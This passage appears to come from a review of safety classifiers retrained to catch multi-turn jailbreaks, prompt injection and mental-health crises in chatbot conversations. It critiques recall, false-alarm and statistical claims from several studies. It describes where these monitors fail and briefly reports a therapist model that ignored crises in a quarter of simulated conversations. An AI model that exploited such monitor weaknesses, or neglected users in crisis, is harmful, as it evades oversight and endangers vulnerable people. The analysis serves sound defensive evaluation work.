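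Kim retrained the guards with QLoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing a compressed copy of each model and training only small matrices added to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the addition has about 131,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Training consisted of three passes through 779 examples in batches of 16, or only about 150 updates.

### Recall on SafeDialBench

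Kim trained each combination of guard and format three times, with a different random seed each time. The table gives the average and standard deviation of recall across the three runs on SafeDialBench's 2,037 English dialogues.

| Guard | Whole dialogues | List with hyphens | List with numbers | Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 75.1% ± 14.3 | 24.1% ± 5.3 | 24.5% ± 4.8 | 17.2% ± 1.2 |
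| Nemotron 8B | 99.0% ± 1.3 | 67.6% ± 23.8 | 87.8% ± 8.7 | 82.9% ± 4.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 54.9% ± 0.0 | 93.8% ± 1.7 | 33.6% ± 2.7 | 30.6% ± 4.1 |

Switching from whole dialogues to the hyphenated list lowered Llama Guard's score by 51 percentage points and raised Qwen3Guard's by 39. Nemotron's score fell by 11 points even with its best list format. An operator using a fourth guard could not predict from these results whether the switch would raise or lower its score.

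Llama Guard's recall on whole dialogues was 65.8%, 67.9% and 91.5% in the three runs. Sampling error on 2,037 dialogues is about 2 points, so nearly all of that spread comes from the randomness of training. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 40% to the maximum of 100%. Using lists still clearly lowered this guard's recall, since no list run reached 30%, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

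Kim suggests that Llama Guard's internal representations may not generalise to compressed formats. But in the study's smaller test, Llama Guard caught 98% of human-written attacks in all three list formats, so the format can't be the whole problem. SafeDialBench may differ more from the training dialogues than the human-written attacks do.

Qwen3Guard's recall was 93.8% with one list format and 33.6% with the other, even though the hyphenated and numbered lists contain the same messages and differ only in the mark at the start of each line. The conversations themselves therefore can't explain the gap. A plausible explanation is that a short training run can leave the guard either very ready or very reluctant to answer "unsafe", depending on small details. Kim counted an attack as detected if the word "unsafe" appeared in the guard's output and didn't use the underlying scores, so the results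 can't distinguish a better detector from one that answers "unsafe" more often.

Two other details weaken the headline comparison for Qwen3Guard. Its recall on whole dialogues was exactly 54.9% in all three runs, while every other combination varied by at least 2 points. Retraining may have had no effect in those runs, perhaps because the software never loaded the new weights. If so, 54.9% would be the score of the guard as released, and a strict one, since a "controversial" verdict doesn't contain the word "unsafe" and would count as a miss. The 93.8% result comes from different random seeds than all the others, and Kim gives no results for the usual seeds with that format.

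Kim also concludes that Qwen3Guard with hyphens "statistically matches" Nemotron on whole dialogues, based on a paired t-test with a p-value of 0.12. The same test on the published per-run figures gives a p-value of about 0.03. Nemotron's worst run (97.5%) also scored higher than Qwen3Guard's best (95.8%), and three runs are too few to show that two methods are equally good.

Training on all three formats at once didn't make the guards more robust. Qwen3Guard's recall on hyphenated lists dropped from 93.8% to 31.4%, and Nemotron's fell to 40.3%, with a standard deviation of 43.5 points. Llama Guard's recall hardly changed.

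### What recall conceals

All 2,037 SafeDialBench dialogues count as harmful, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms. Nemotron scored 100.0% in one run, which could mean that it detects harm extremely well or that it flags nearly any long conversation.

Training on whole dialogues, as Kim describes it, could cause false alarms. Kim's cost estimate assumes that guards are trained on each dialogue as it stands after every turn. If each of these partial dialogues carried the label of the full dialogue, an opening question about how ordinary locks work would be labelled unsafe whenever an attack followed, and a guard trained on many such examples could learn to flag innocent openings. It is unclear whether the tested guards were trained this way or how the partial dialogues were labelled.

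Kim measured false positives only for Llama Guard on conversations formatted as lists, with one training run per format. The test set was a subset of the human-written MHJ collection, with 102 attacks and 93 harmless dialogues. Llama Guard caught 100 of the attacks in each format. It wrongly flagged one harmless dialogue each in the hyphen and number formats (1.1%) and two in the Python format (2.2%). With one error in 93, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. The original MHJ collection contains only attacks, and Kim doesn't explain where the harmless dialogues came from. They may have been easy to tell apart from the attacks.

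Only one retrained guard has a published false positive rate, and it missed three quarters of SafeDialBench when it used lists. Nemotron and Qwen3Guard, which had high recall, have no published false positive rate after this retraining, and neither does any guard that Kim trained on whole dialogues.

Kim's study also has no results for the guards as released. Its "baseline" is a guard retrained on whole dialogues, so the study can't show that retraining helped any of the three guards. Before retraining, Nemotron might already have caught nearly all of SafeDialBench, and Llama Guard might have done better than 75.1%.

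*LLaVAShield* shows that recall on SafeDialBench can be misleading. The researchers retrained a general image-and-text model on 4,045 conversations to judge the user and the chatbot separately. On held-out conversations from the same dataset, recall for harmful users rose from 0.6% to 91.8%, with no false alarms among 160 harmless users. Llama Guard 4, unmodified, caught 7.6% of the harmful users. On SafeDialBench, the retrained model's recall was 99.1%, about the same as Nemotron's, but it also flagged the user in 15.1% of 1,000 harmless WildChat conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had a recall of only 45.9% on SafeDialBench, but it flagged the user in 3.8% of the WildChat conversations.

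An operator with mostly ordinary traffic might be better off with the model that has less than half the other's recall. The jump from no false alarms to 15.1% also shows that tests on held-out data from the same source as the training data can completely fail to reveal false alarms.

Too much training can cause similar damage. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes retraining Llama Prompt Guard 2, Meta's small attack classifier, to detect malicious instructions planted in text that AI agents read. The task doesn't involve conversations, but the study tracks both kinds of error after each pass through the training data.

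| Stage | Recall | False positive rate, all harmless texts | False positive rate, Wikipedia texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 13.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| After one pass | 87.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| After two passes | 90.7% | 2.6% | 31.1% |
| After three passes | 92.9% | 4.7% | 47.2% |

The last two passes added 5 points of recall, but the guard ended up flagging almost half of the harmless Wikipedia texts, apparently because it had learned to treat the type of source as a sign of an attack. Anyone who looked only at recall would have picked the third version. The released model already had an AUC of 0.93, so lowering its threshold would have caught some of the missed attacks without retraining.

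### A before-and-after test on mental-health conversations

The clearest comparison of a released guard before and after retraining on dialogues involves people in crisis rather than jailbreaks. In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) retrained the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3Guard to spot users of a therapy chatbot who may be about to harm themselves or someone else. Most of the team works at Sword Health, which develops such chatbots.

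One language model played patients and another played the therapist in about 300 scenarios, some of which escalated gradually while others calmed down again. This produced 5,812 labeled user messages, 62% of them safe. Each message has its own label, whereas Kim's training data distinguish only between attack dialogues and harmless ones. A message can be labeled safe after an unsafe one if the user withdraws a threat, so the guard can learn that an unsafe message doesn't make every later message unsafe. The model that assigned the labels could also read the user's later messages, which the guard can't do in use.

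For the test, ten licensed psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three others labelled each user message after seeing the conversation up to that point. The table shows AUC and the false positive rate per message at two levels of recall. Qwen3Guard is in strict mode, which counts messages rated "controversial" as unsafe and gave better results here.

| Guard | AUC | False positive rate at 90% recall | False positive rate at 95% recall |
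|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, as released | 0.946 | 16.4% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, retrained | 0.981 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, as released | 0.953 | 15.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, retrained | 0.982 | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, new risk definitions | 0.970 | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, new risk definitions | 0.740 | 71.3% | 79.9% |

At 90% recall, retraining cut the 8B guard's false positive rate to about a fifth of its previous level. The conversations average 17 user messages, so the released guard would raise about 2.4 false alarms per conversation and the retrained one about 0.5. Even one false alarm in every two conversations would be too many if each alarm ended the chat. Farinhas and colleagues instead use an alarm to prompt the chatbot to respond to the risk.

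Only about 42 of the test set's 1,134 user messages are unsafe, and they come from 17 of the 67 conversations. The difference between 90% and 95% recall is therefore about two messages. The researchers also read the false positive rates off the test set itself, so an operator who had to choose a threshold beforehand might do worse.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from handling conversations better. Retraining taught Qwen3Guard a new definition of risk, which treats past trauma and figures of speech such as "drowning in work" as safe. The released guard follows Qwen's broader categories, so some of its false alarms may have been correct under them. Llama Guard 3 8B received the new definitions in its prompt, without retraining, and its false positive rate at 90% recall was 6.6%, less than half that of the released Qwen3Guard 8B. Much of Qwen3Guard's improvement could therefore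 come from the definitions. Isolating what it learned about dialogue would have required testing the guards with and without the earlier messages.

The two Llama Guard rows show that the 8B model did far better than the 1B model with the same definitions and conversations. This makes it more likely that size partly explains the 1B model's poor results with history in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but it doesn't show that the 8B model benefits from history.

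Farinhas and colleagues also ran 725 simulated conversations in which the user began with everyday stress and brought up a crisis at a set point. The language model GLM-4.6, acting as the therapist, carried on without a proper safety response in 25.1% of them. Adding the retrained 4B guard lowered this to 7.6%. The released Qwen3Guard wasn't part of this test, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from retraining. GLM-4.6 also judged the outcomes, which may have favoured the retrained guard because GLM-4.6 had played the patients in the guard's training dialogues and supplied the labels.

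Retraining can also make a guard less able to adapt to policy changes. *LLaVAShield* tested harmful conversations after removing the violated rule from the written policy, which should change the verdict to "safe". The paper's model did this correctly in all 100 test cases, while a version trained without examples of relaxed policies failed in all 100. Meta had included similar examples when it trained the first Llama Guard. A guard retrained on dialogues under one fixed policy could lose this ability, and neither Kim nor Farinhas and colleagues tested for it.

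### Detectors built for dialogues

Some teams have trained a separate model instead of adapting a released guard. In *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used human-annotated dialogues to train a moderator that looks for hidden malicious intent and warns the chatbot, which then decides how to respond.

In June 2026, Hu and colleagues at Zscaler reported the strongest results for a purpose-built detector, with a recall of 92.1% and a false positive rate of 2.8% on their own benchmark of 14,038 conversations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had a recall of 78.3% and a false positive rate of 5.8%. The researchers trained their detector on 98,626 conversations, more than 100 times as many as Kim used. Zscaler sells security products, and its researchers generated more than half of the benchmark's attacks, using several of the same strategies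 as in the training data. They didn't test Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard or any other released guard, so their results don't show how far open guards lag behind the detector. When they replaced the part of the detector that relates turns to each other with a simple average over turns, recall fell to 75.6% and the false positive rate rose to 4.6%.
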